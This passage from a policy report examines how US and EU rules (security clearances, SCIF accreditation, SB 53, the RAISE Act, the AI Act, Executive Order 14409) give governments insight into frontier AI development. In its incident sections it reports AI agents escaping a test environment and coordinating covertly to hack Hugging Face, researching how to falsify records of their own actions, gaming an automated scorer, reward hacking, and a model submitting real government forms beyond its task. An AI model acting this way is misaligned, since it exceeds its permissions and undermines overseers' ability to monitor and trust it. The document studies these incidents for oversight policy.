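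The Pentagon's procedures must also provide "reasonable protection" for trade secrets, which would include most of what a frontier developer knows about training. The phrase lets officials decide how much protection is reasonable. The statute also gives strong protection from lawsuits, because anyone who alleges wilful misconduct must prove it by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases.

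A parallel reporting law, the U.S. Code's *Reports to the intelligence community on penetrations of networks and information systems*, covers companies that work for intelligence agencies. A developer that served both the Pentagon and an intelligence agency might have to report the same break-in under both laws.

### Accrediting a room for intelligence secrets

Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) concerns intelligence sources and methods, and it needs more protection than an ordinary clearance provides. Only people whom an agency has admitted to a particular compartment may see the information in it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the US intelligence agencies. Its *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 705, requires companies and agencies to store, process and discuss SCI only in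 an accredited facility, or SCIF.

Accreditation is an official decision, after inspection, that a facility may hold protected information. For a SCIF, the head of an intelligence agency or a named delegate makes it. Under ODNI's *Standards for the Accreditation and Reciprocal Use of Sensitive Compartmented Information* (2010), since revised, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. Before building starts, the company prepares a construction security plan, which covers how to stop anyone from planting a device or learning the layout during the work. ODNI's *ICS 705-1* also makes the accrediting official responsible for seeing that the design deals with the likely threats at an acceptable cost.
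2. The company completes a checklist that describes the finished facility, and writes its operating procedures and emergency plan.
3. A specialist checks whether equipment gives off signals that an eavesdropper could pick up outside the walls. The accrediting official can also order a search for hidden microphones and cameras.
4. The accrediting official, or a delegate, inspects the facility and reviews the documents.
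5. If the facility passes, the agency issues a letter that states what it may hold, how staff may use it, and any requirements that the agency has waived.
6. Officials re-evaluate the facility periodically. They must accredit it again after major modifications, or when the threat or the sensitivity of its work changes.

An agency that withdraws a site's accreditation must notify ODNI, and the site's users must remove every trace of the secret work before the site returns to normal use. A 2022 revision also requires accreditation letters to carry an expiry date where applicable, according to *What's different in ICS 705-02, released in early 2022*, by Adamo Security, which builds such sites.

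The detailed building rules are changing. NCSC's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020), from ODNI's counterintelligence centre, set out version 1.5. In January 2025 the Director of National Intelligence required all such facilities to meet Directive 705 by the end of 2028, according to the Security Industry Association (2026), a trade body. A memo of May 2026 then removed the planning mechanism that many contractors had used to prepare for that deadline, according to the property firm Cushman & Wakefield, which identifies version 1.5.1 as the current baseline. A stricter revision is coming, and existing facilities will not be exempt from future requirements. A developer that designed a data centre to today's rules might have to alter it soon after it opened.

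The process is also slow. Industry representatives told the March meeting that facility accreditation takes 12 to 18 months. A frontier developer might finish one model and start another before its new building could legally hold SCI. Authorising a classified computer system is a separate step that took DCSA 64 days on average.

### Whether frontier weights can be secret

Directive 705 applies where SCI is present, and Part 117 applies where a company needs access to classified information. A data centre does not need accreditation merely because its contents are valuable. The weights of a privately developed model normally fall outside both rules, because Executive Order 13526, which governs most classification, lets officials classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that someone else produces for it. Paying for the locks, guards and monitoring around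 a commercial model would not give an agency the power to classify it.

Nuclear weapons information is a possible exception. Part 117 defines Restricted Data as "all data" about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, and does not require that the government produced it. If a model could generate accurate, previously secret weapon designs, officials might argue that the law already restricted some of its outputs. Treating the weights themselves as Restricted Data would be a much larger step, and a developer would have good grounds to contest it.

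Published government plans do not settle whether frontier weights must be kept in accredited facilities. The high-security computing facilities that NSPM-11 calls for would need accreditation under Directive 705 if they held SCI, but they are not for developers' own training runs. The revoked order of January 2025 did concern such runs, but it did not specify its security standards, so it is unclear whether they would have included accreditation. Section 1513 of the 2026 defence law comes closest to linking frontier weights to accreditation, because it requires the most capable AI that the Pentagon acquires to have protection similar to that of national security systems.

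Accreditation would also not prove that a site had reached SL5, the top level of RAND's security scale. A letter of accreditation certifies that a facility meets government requirements for its construction and use. Thick walls and shielded cables would help against spies outside the building but do little about a flaw in the software that loads the weights onto the chips.

An agency that wanted similar protection for commercial model weights could copy the building rules into a funding agreement. It would also have to include inspection rights in the agreement, because neither Part 117 nor Directive 705 would provide them. The agency could use the same inspectors but limit them to physical security, which might be the easiest arrangement for a developer to accept.

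### Keeping only a government copy in the accredited site

In the simplest design, the developer still trains the model on its commercial cluster, then sends a copy of the weights to an accredited site, where an agency runs the model on secret data or adapts it for secret tasks. Nothing that has been exposed to classified information leaves the site.

Only the people who maintain the government copy, perhaps a few dozen, need clearances. The accrediting official studies the site that holds the copy, and DCSA's reviewers examine the classified work. Neither has a routine reason to visit the training cluster. The government can tell from deliveries how often the developer finishes a new model, but only after each training run is over.

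The agency could learn much more by using the model, since it could test the copy on its own problems. It would do so as a customer, however, and the building's accreditation would not override any contract terms that barred safety testing or limited what the agency could measure.

This design protects the government's secrets well but does little for the developer's weights because, as with a CMMC enclave, an identical copy of them stays on the commercial network. The developer's clearance helps a little, because the duty to report possible espionage extends to the commercial site, but it does not provide for inspections of how the developer guards the weights there.

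### Putting the training run in the accredited site

If the training run itself took place in an accredited site, the original weights would have the same protection as the government's copy from the first checkpoint. The developer could also train on classified data. That would require far more of its staff to enter the classified system:

| | Government copy only | Training run inside |
|---|---|---|
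| Who needs a clearance | A small support team | Most people who work on the run |
| What the accrediting official sees | The facility that holds the copy | The building that holds the training cluster |
| What DCSA can review | Classified use and adaptation | The run itself, if it is classified work |
| What a growing cluster triggers | Nothing | Possibly a new accreditation |
| When officials could learn of a new model | On delivery | Before training starts |

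Staffing would be a serious obstacle because frontier developers recruit researchers from many countries, and Part 117 allows non-US citizens only limited access, up to the Secret level. Non-citizens could still write code on an outside system for cleared colleagues to bring in, but they could not inspect or fix a failing run. The resulting delays would be expensive when they left thousands of chips idle.

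The building process would reveal the planned scale of training. The accrediting official would learn the data centre's size and layout when approving its design, and the developer would have to describe the computers to get its classified system authorised. Officials would therefore know the cluster's maximum computing power before the run began, and would learn of any later change large enough to require a new review.

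Officials might also learn about a model's capabilities through the re-accreditation rule, which requires a site to obtain a new accreditation when the sensitivity of its programmes changes. The rule was written with intelligence programmes in mind, but a large improvement in a model's ability to find software flaws could arguably count as such a change. The developer would then have to tell the accrediting official that the work had become more sensitive, and probably explain why. A cautious developer might avoid the need for later updates by requesting the highest level of protection from the start.

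How much officials learned about the model itself would depend on why the run was classified. If a developer rented space in a secure site for an ordinary commercial run that used no secrets, reviewers would check the doors, the staff and the shared systems, but would have little reason to examine the training data or the test results.

If the government commissioned a training run as classified work, reviewers could follow it from planning to delivery. The developer's yearly self-inspection would have to include a sample of the documents its staff had classified because they drew on existing classified information. The agency that ordered the work would also have to tell the developer which facts about the run were classified. To decide sensibly whether to classify the training data, the number of chips or the results of a cyber-attack test, officials would first have to learn something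 about each, which they would have no reason to do if a subsidy paid only for walls and guards.

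## Incident reporting rules written for AI developers

The duties that come with clearances and accredited sites apply only to companies that want access to government secrets. California, New York and the European Union have written reporting rules that apply to frontier developers whether or not they take public money. These rules mostly cover harm done by a model rather than theft of the model, and the two American laws barely cover stolen weights. They can still give officials more insight into how models are developed than most security rules do, because a full explanation of an incident caused by a developer's own AI agent has to include how the company trained and tested the agent.

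### The duties in California, New York and the EU

California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out how they will report them.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code) |
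|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "critical safety incident" | Essentially the same | A "serious incident" |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days depending on the harm; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services; urgent reports go to the police or another suitable authority | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office, part of the European Commission |
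| Stolen weights | Only if death or bodily injury results | Essentially the same | The code names them expressly |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests, but the state may pass reports to other agencies and the federal government | Apparently a similar exemption | Officials must protect trade secrets, but may use reports to enforce the Act |

SB 53 counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

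- Someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm. The law reserves this term for risks on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

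These thresholds are high, and Fischer and Presta (2026) conclude in *AI Goes Off Script* that no case of an AI agent breaking out has clearly met them so far.

If a foreign state copied a developer's weights and used them quietly, the developer would have no incident to report to California. The duty would begin only if the thief later used the model to hurt somebody and the developer learned of the connection. CIRCIA would probably require a report of the theft itself once its final rule is in force.

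New York's legislature originally passed a broader bill. It made the theft or escape of model weights, and a model acting without a user's request, reportable when the event gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law close to California's, so New York will receive reports sooner than California, but about much the same small set of events. So will Illinois under SB 315, which Fischer and Presta describe as having the same 72-hour window as New York's law and essentially the same definition.

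A California incident report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief plain statement of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model. A company could fit all of that on one page without describing a training run.

SB 53 gives the state more information through a separate duty that applies even without an incident. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, a developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. These summaries give the state a regular view of internal use, which the Pentagon's clause, CIRCIA and security assessments barely cover. That view is fairly limited, since the developer writes both the assessment and the summary.

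The EU code asks for much more once an incident has occurred. The first report must identify the model and set out the chain of events. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. By the final report, it must supply a root cause analysis that includes the model outputs that led to the incident and any safety measures that failed, along with related patterns from its monitoring, such as data on near misses. The root cause might be an unpatched server if an outsider stole the weights, and could easily lie in the model's training if the model caused the incident.

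CIRCIA bars the government from using a company's own report to regulate it, but none of these laws has a similar limit. The AI Office is itself the regulator, and the Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Developers' lawyers therefore have good reason to keep reports brief and to argue that doubtful cases fall below the reporting threshold.

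### The White House asks for reports

As Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November, no US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its agents have broken out. The Trump administration spent the autumn trying to obtain such reports without such a law.

On 29 September, President Trump announced an accord on "super intelligence", his administration's preferred term for AI. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it and committed to four layers of controls and audits. The President has called the accord "morally binding", which suggests that it isn't legally binding.

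Days later, Trump named Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, to lead a Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the Force has no statutory authority.

Its first case came from Anthropic, which had asked a model in testing to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that when the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and found no compromise of its systems, so the episode would probably not have counted as a breach under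 any of the security rules. Anthropic told the department about the episode on 8 October.

The next day the Force declared that AI companies must disclose and remedy incidents involving their models. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the Force's statement, which Axios obtained first, treated this as a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. The statement specified no penalty or means of enforcement.

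The Force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology. That period ends in mid-February 2027. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Michael will build the system for developers to give early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The Force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but the Force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

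The administration has other ways to pressure a developer. Emil Michael has said he would use export controls and other executive tools against companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. A developer that relied on the government for security help would be even easier to pressure, because officials could withdraw that help.

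In November the Force may have changed its approach. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reports that officials at a White House meeting advised agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for 12 months, to encourage them to volunteer reports of critical incidents. The evidence is weak because Emergent sells software, its article relies on an unnamed official, and it places the meeting both on a Thursday and on 14 November, which was a Saturday. If the account is right, the Force has adopted the reasoning behind CIRCIA's limits on regulatory use. But the Force can only advise agencies, and its advice would not bind state regulators or stop private lawsuits.

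The same article says Michael is working with companies on a standard way to report incidents. No form, deadline or list of recipients appeared to be public by early December. Once in place, the federal system could also change reporting in California, because SB 53 allows the state to accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard, even one that exists only as guidance, in place of its own incident reports.

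The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, would create a statutory duty to report incidents, but it would leave out most of what has worried people in 2026. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require reports only of a short list of events, such as ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage or a loss of control, and only when they occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". That would exclude the incident in which Anthropic's model sent the visa forms, because the model was in testing at the time.

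### What counts as an AI control incident

On 16 October, the day after the Force's meeting, three agencies published guidance with a much wider definition. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The guidance uses the term "SI control incident", and "AI control incident" means the same thing here. Such an incident has three elements:

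1. One or more AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take. An action still counts as instructed if it was an attacker who directed the agent, for example through hidden text in a web page.
2. The actions compromise a policy, control or security measure of the operator, which may be explicit or implicit.
3. The purpose of that measure was to define the agent's task or to keep humans in charge of it.

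A control incident can happen during development, evaluation or use, and it need not affect anyone outside the company. A near miss is an event that presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from a cyber incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's systems. An agent that moved money without permission might cause only a control incident. If a spy stole a model's weights, that would be a cyber incident but not a control incident, because a person did it.

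"Notify Government" is the ninth of the ten practices. The guidance lists it separately from coordinating with affected parties and sharing information publicly, so a developer that had done both would still need to notify the government to follow the guidance. Because the guidance is voluntary, it carries no penalty for a developer that doesn't.

Recent incidents suggest that reminding developers to report is not enough. Fischer and Presta describe how OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and accepted that it should have shared early findings before finishing its investigation. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when the *Wall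 Street Journal* asked for comment.

### When the intruder is the developer's own model

Most breach reports cover roughly the same things: who got in, what they were able to do, what they wanted, which weakness they used, and how the company stopped them. When the intruder is a foreign spy, the report describes the spy and the company's defences but reveals very little about the models the company is building.

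If the intruder is an agent that the company built, answering the same questions reveals some of the company's research. To identify the intruder, the company has to name a model, perhaps one that nobody outside knew existed. A description of the agent's abilities is a capability result. Its goal depends on the task the company set and how the company scores success, and it probably went beyond the task because of what training rewarded. The containment measures may also include stopping a training run.

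A company could truthfully report only that "an internal test system exceeded its permissions." That might satisfy a form that asks for a brief statement, but it would be useless to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has argued that a full investigation should examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that such an investigation could take weeks or months. The investigator would learn about the training process in detail.

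### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

The best test so far is the case that prompted METR's proposal. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could hack. Agents running on those models escaped their isolated test environment and, between 11 and 13 July, compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

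Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face the next day, told the company, and disclosed it publicly on 21 July.

This was clearly an AI control incident. Some agents received requests and assignments from other agents on the message board, and METR thinks they may have treated these as instructions. That probably does not affect the classification, because the October definition depends on whether the operator or an attacker directed the agent, and another of the operator's agents is neither.

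The incident was much harder to fit into the reporting laws. Californian officials said that it did not meet the state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Nobody was hurt, so most of the definition does not apply. It is less clear whether the part about deception does. METR found that agents had researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and that roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined contained small, successful trials. The test was designed to provoke hacking rather than deception. However, OpenAI found that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and saw little evidence that they tried to evade human reviewers. The law also requires a materially higher catastrophic risk, and officials could reasonably conclude that a scheme to cheat on a test did not show one. New York's original bill would have been easier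 to apply, since it covered models that acted without a user's request.

Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act required the incident to be reported. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that it did, but that future incidents may not be reportable. Fischer and Presta think the Act's definition arguably does not cover the incident, because the attack caused no death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. The Commission's guidance adds cybersecurity breaches to that list but is not binding.

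The AI Act also generally exempts research and testing on a model before the developer puts it on the market. METR estimated that about 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use. If the research model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument that the Act did not apply.

OpenAI notified the EU anyway. The AI Office judged what it received insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the office's first formal requests for information to 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. By October the two break-ins had led it to send requests to both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose model had gained access to three outside organisations.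 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The Act allows the office to fine a company that does not answer or gives misleading information.

The deadlines themselves would have made little difference, because OpenAI published before any of them would have passed. Counting from 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, New York's 72 hours would have ended on 23 July, the EU code's five days on 25 July and California's 15 days on 4 August.

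An earlier reporting trigger might have made a difference. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced unusual network activity to a cyber evaluation, and on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. On 5 July, staff found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service, and they took the service offline. The evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Both events came before the attack on Hugging Face and would probably have qualified as control incidents or near misses, but no law required OpenAI to report either one outside the company.

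### What the two accounts made known

OpenAI and METR each published a long account in the weeks that followed. Between them, they made something known about each of the six things a government might want to know about model development:

| Kind of information | What became public |
|---|---|
| That training runs exist | OpenAI had an unreleased research model and models derived from it, and stopped training them on 25 July. A separate internal model came from the same family as its next model, Astra |
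| Computing scale | Only that the research model was "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Training data | Examples of training tasks, including some that were accidentally impossible and some on which a model earned rewards for cheating |
| Weights and checkpoints | OpenAI moved the research model's checkpoints to restricted storage and removed other available copies |
| Capability and safety results | How the models behaved in the hacking test, which included 198 tasks out of 898 that no model had ever solved, and how misbehaviour changed during training |
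| Internal use | A small number of staff used the research model, for research only |

The results on training are the most striking, because no security inspection would have produced them. To find out why the agents had misbehaved, OpenAI reviewed the research model's training runs, using AI tools to study the written reasoning from millions of task attempts. It found that cheating had become more common over those runs. In one run, the model increasingly probed parts of its environment that it was not supposed to touch. The rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed about the same, but the serious cases rose sharply.

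OpenAI also explained some likely causes. It had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and some training tasks had rewarded the model for getting around limits. This explanation could reveal something to competitors about how OpenAI trains its agents and show governments which kinds of training to worry about.

OpenAI kept much private, including how many chips the runs used, what they cost and what most of the training data was. It published charts for only "some part of training" and gave no absolute measure of the model's size. Citing intellectual property, it also removed from METR's report some context about how the research model was trained and used. Readers can thus learn a lot about a model's behaviour from this kind of incident report but almost nothing about computing power, which a security assessor could estimate from an equipment inventory.

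### Who obtained the information, and by what right

Governments had a legal right to very little of this. OpenAI decided who would see most of it:

| Who | What they obtained | By what right |
|---|---|---|
| The public | OpenAI's technical report and METR's findings | None, as OpenAI chose to publish and to let METR publish |
| METR and a Redwood Research scientist | About 1,300 agent transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files, and conversations with nine researchers | An agreement with OpenAI |
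| CrowdStrike, a security company | Material for checking OpenAI's main findings | OpenAI engaged it to assist its lawyers |
| Hugging Face | Evidence that linked OpenAI's agents to the break-in | None, as the two companies cooperated |
| The EU's AI Office | OpenAI's notification and other voluntary documents, then the power to demand more | The AI Act, for the formal request |
| California | No mandatory report | Officials considered the incident below the threshold |
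| US federal agencies | Nothing that a law clearly required | None |

Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, that members of Congress had demanded urgent action. However, a demand from individual members does not oblige a company to hand anything over.

METR had the best access of any outsider. Under an agreement reached on 29 July, three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They took no fee, although OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000, to help analyse the transcripts. They could read the agents' original reasoning, which OpenAI attested it had not redacted. OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data when they pointed out gaps. The researchers praised its staff as forthcoming.

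The agreement also limited the investigation to seven questions about what the agents did between 26 June and 13 July. It excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were effective. The researchers could not run the research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private report contained more than 100 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the published report to 30. METR stated that, apart from what it noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

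OpenAI is therefore the public's only source on the training causes. METR did not check that part of OpenAI's report and did not see the report before publication. The account is detailed and often unflattering to OpenAI, which makes it more credible, but OpenAI was investigating itself and chose which training run to chart.

METR's researchers also acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in the future, and that this concern affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. A government investigator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about being invited back, but OpenAI's researchers might be much less willing to talk.

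### Near misses and the reporting threshold

GovAI recommends that reporting laws cover near misses, along with incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also wants independent investigations of the more serious cases, rules on what data developers must preserve, and a trial of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. The events of 27 June and 5 July support the first proposal, since a report on either might have prompted someone outside OpenAI to ask whether the evaluations should continue.

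Extending the duty to training would have a larger effect than GovAI's summary suggests. According to OpenAI, all current frontier models engage in reward hacking, earning a reward in training without doing the task as intended. Most cases are harmless, such as looking up an answer on a public website, and OpenAI says it patches the great majority of those it observes. But training involves millions of attempts at tasks, and a developer that had to report every attempt to get around a limit would be reporting constantly. A rule meant to apply only when something went wrong would then give the regulator a steady account of how each new model was developing.

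The reporting threshold therefore largely determines whether lawmakers get event-driven or routine visibility. California's threshold is so high that officials hear nothing about a year in which agents from several developers broke into other organisations. If developers had to report every near miss in training, officials would receive more reports than they could read, and developers might look less carefully for problems they would have to report. The October guidance does not settle where the threshold should be, because it covers only "significant" actions and leaves a scoring system for severity to future work.

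A sensible compromise would combine prompt reports of serious incidents, such as an agent leaving its test environment, with regular summaries of lesser ones. California already collects summaries on internal use every three months. Developers also have some of the material already. In September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment along with six more incidents, according to *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026).

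### Control incidents under a security agreement

An agency that funded a developer's security could make the October guidance binding by writing the guidance's definition into the funding agreement. Security is hard to separate in practice from the behaviour of the developer's own AI agents, although the developer might object that the money was for keeping thieves out and that agent behaviour is a separate matter of safety. OpenAI's alert on 19 July came from a cybersecurity monitoring tool, and at first nothing linked it to Hugging Face. A security team that finds an unknown administrator account has to start investigating before it knows whether a spy or an AI agent created it.

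An agreement that copied the Pentagon's 72-hour clause could cover these incidents without mentioning AI agents, because the clause applies regardless of who caused an incident. If OpenAI had accepted such a clause for its whole research network, it would probably have had to report its 5 July discovery by 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. An agreement covering only the systems holding model weights might not have required a report, because the agents had taken over a service that supplied software packages.

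The agency could then ask for forensic access, which would expose more about training than any other part of a security agreement. If the intruder was an AI agent, investigators would need its transcripts and instructions as well as disk images and logs, and probably the records of the training runs that shaped it. The Pentagon's clause could plausibly let them ask for all of these. A developer would be wise to settle in advance which training records investigators may read, whether they may take copies, and whether the agency may use what it learns for anything besides preventing another incident.

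## Direct government access to models and developers

Officials learn about a model only indirectly from breach reports and security inspections, which cover the systems that hold it or the trouble it has caused. They could learn more by testing the model themselves or by stationing people at its developer. In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration began reviewing some models before release, and several proposals would station examiners at developers permanently. Neither approach depends on the government paying for security.

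### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, three days before he issued NSPM-11, the memorandum that offers developers free security help. The text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a review of models' cyber capabilities:

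1. The agencies develop classified tests and a threshold score. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model meets the threshold, even while the model is still under development.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
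4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The aim is to let organisations such as infrastructure operators strengthen their defences before attackers can use the model.

Anthropic had already done something similar on its own. It delayed the release of Claude Mythos, a model that could find thousands of unknown software flaws, and gave 150 organisations and cyber defence experts a preview, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*.

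An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days. Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing in May because he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, called the cut to 30 days a "game changer" that would let developers take part without delaying their releases. It would avoid delays only if a developer already spends about a month on its own checks before sharing a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the concern that the review may be too short to identify the risks.

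The order makes the government's access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The requirements on use could include a limit like CIRCIA's. But the order leaves the details to the framework that the agencies were to design, and the administration has kept it secret.

Another clause provides that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. This gives developers only limited protection, because it applies only to what the section itself authorises, and a later clause preserves any powers that agencies already have under other laws. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that believed officials were licensing its models in practice could not sue under the order, though it might have other legal grounds.

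### What officials could learn in 30 days

The review would give the government its own evidence of what a model can do, which breach reports and security assessments do not provide. The order's tests cover only cyber capabilities, so they would not show whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Officials might also test for that while they had access, unless the framework forbids it.

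The order does not specify whether officials receive a copy of the weights or only use the model on the developer's servers. With a copy, officials could run any test in private, but the weights could then be stolen from the government as well as from the developer. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target. It also expects that participating developers may face "more probing questions" about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of attempts to make it misbehave. A developer could presumably refuse to answer, since participation is voluntary.

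The largest gap is models that developers use only internally. The 30-day period runs up to a planned release to trusted partners, so it never starts for these models. Even if the framework had been in force before the July break-in at Hugging Face, officials would have seen OpenAI's unreleased research model only if the company had volunteered it.

The order provides no money to developers, and the government asks for the same access whether or not a developer accepts security help. The NSA is involved in both programmes and runs the partnerships that deliver the free help. A developer that wants the help might therefore hesitate to refuse the review, even though neither document makes one a condition of the other.

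### Who checks the NSA

The NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this weakens the review's credibility, because no outside experts can catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models first and that cleared agencies keep the final decision. These centres don't depend on developers for money, and they already have secure buildings and suitable staff. But they work for the same agencies that the order puts in charge, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the government.

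Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute think tank, objects on the developers' behalf. In Breaking Defense, he complains that a company can decline to hand over its model but "can't decline the label", which comes from a classified test that the company can't see or contest. The order does allow officials to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

No official appears to have replied directly to the criticism that one agency has both roles. The order requires the NSA's director to consult the National Cyber Director, the head of CISA and others, but the director would still make the decision. A better defence is that there may be no good alternative. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the leading models. That is a reason for the NSA to run the tests, but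 not for preventing outsiders from checking them.

The secrecy of the framework makes such checks harder. The administration finished it in August and still had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Tucker (2026) reports in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many details of the process were confidential from the start. The NSA's deputy director has said the agency wants access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

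A large reported exemption covers American open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, according to Hess (2026) in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the companies that have read the rules are big ones, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A small developer could have trouble finding out whether the review applied to it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, lists further uncertainties, including whether a participating developer may still share its model with foreign governments. This restriction, if it exists, could matter to Britain and the EU, which also test models.

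### Models that officials reportedly held back

On 6 December, VandeHei reported for Axios that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. He wrote that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models", but did not name the models or their developers, or make clear whether officials gave orders or the companies agreed to requests. He compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime" but also calls the government's handling of it smart and proactive. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) repeated the account for The Next Web, which had not independently verified it.

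No official appeared to have confirmed or denied the claim that the government had rejected any models. The closest to an official response was a statement by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, which the White House circulated that weekend. Clayton called cooperation between the companies and the government essential to national security, but he was responding to news about encryption.

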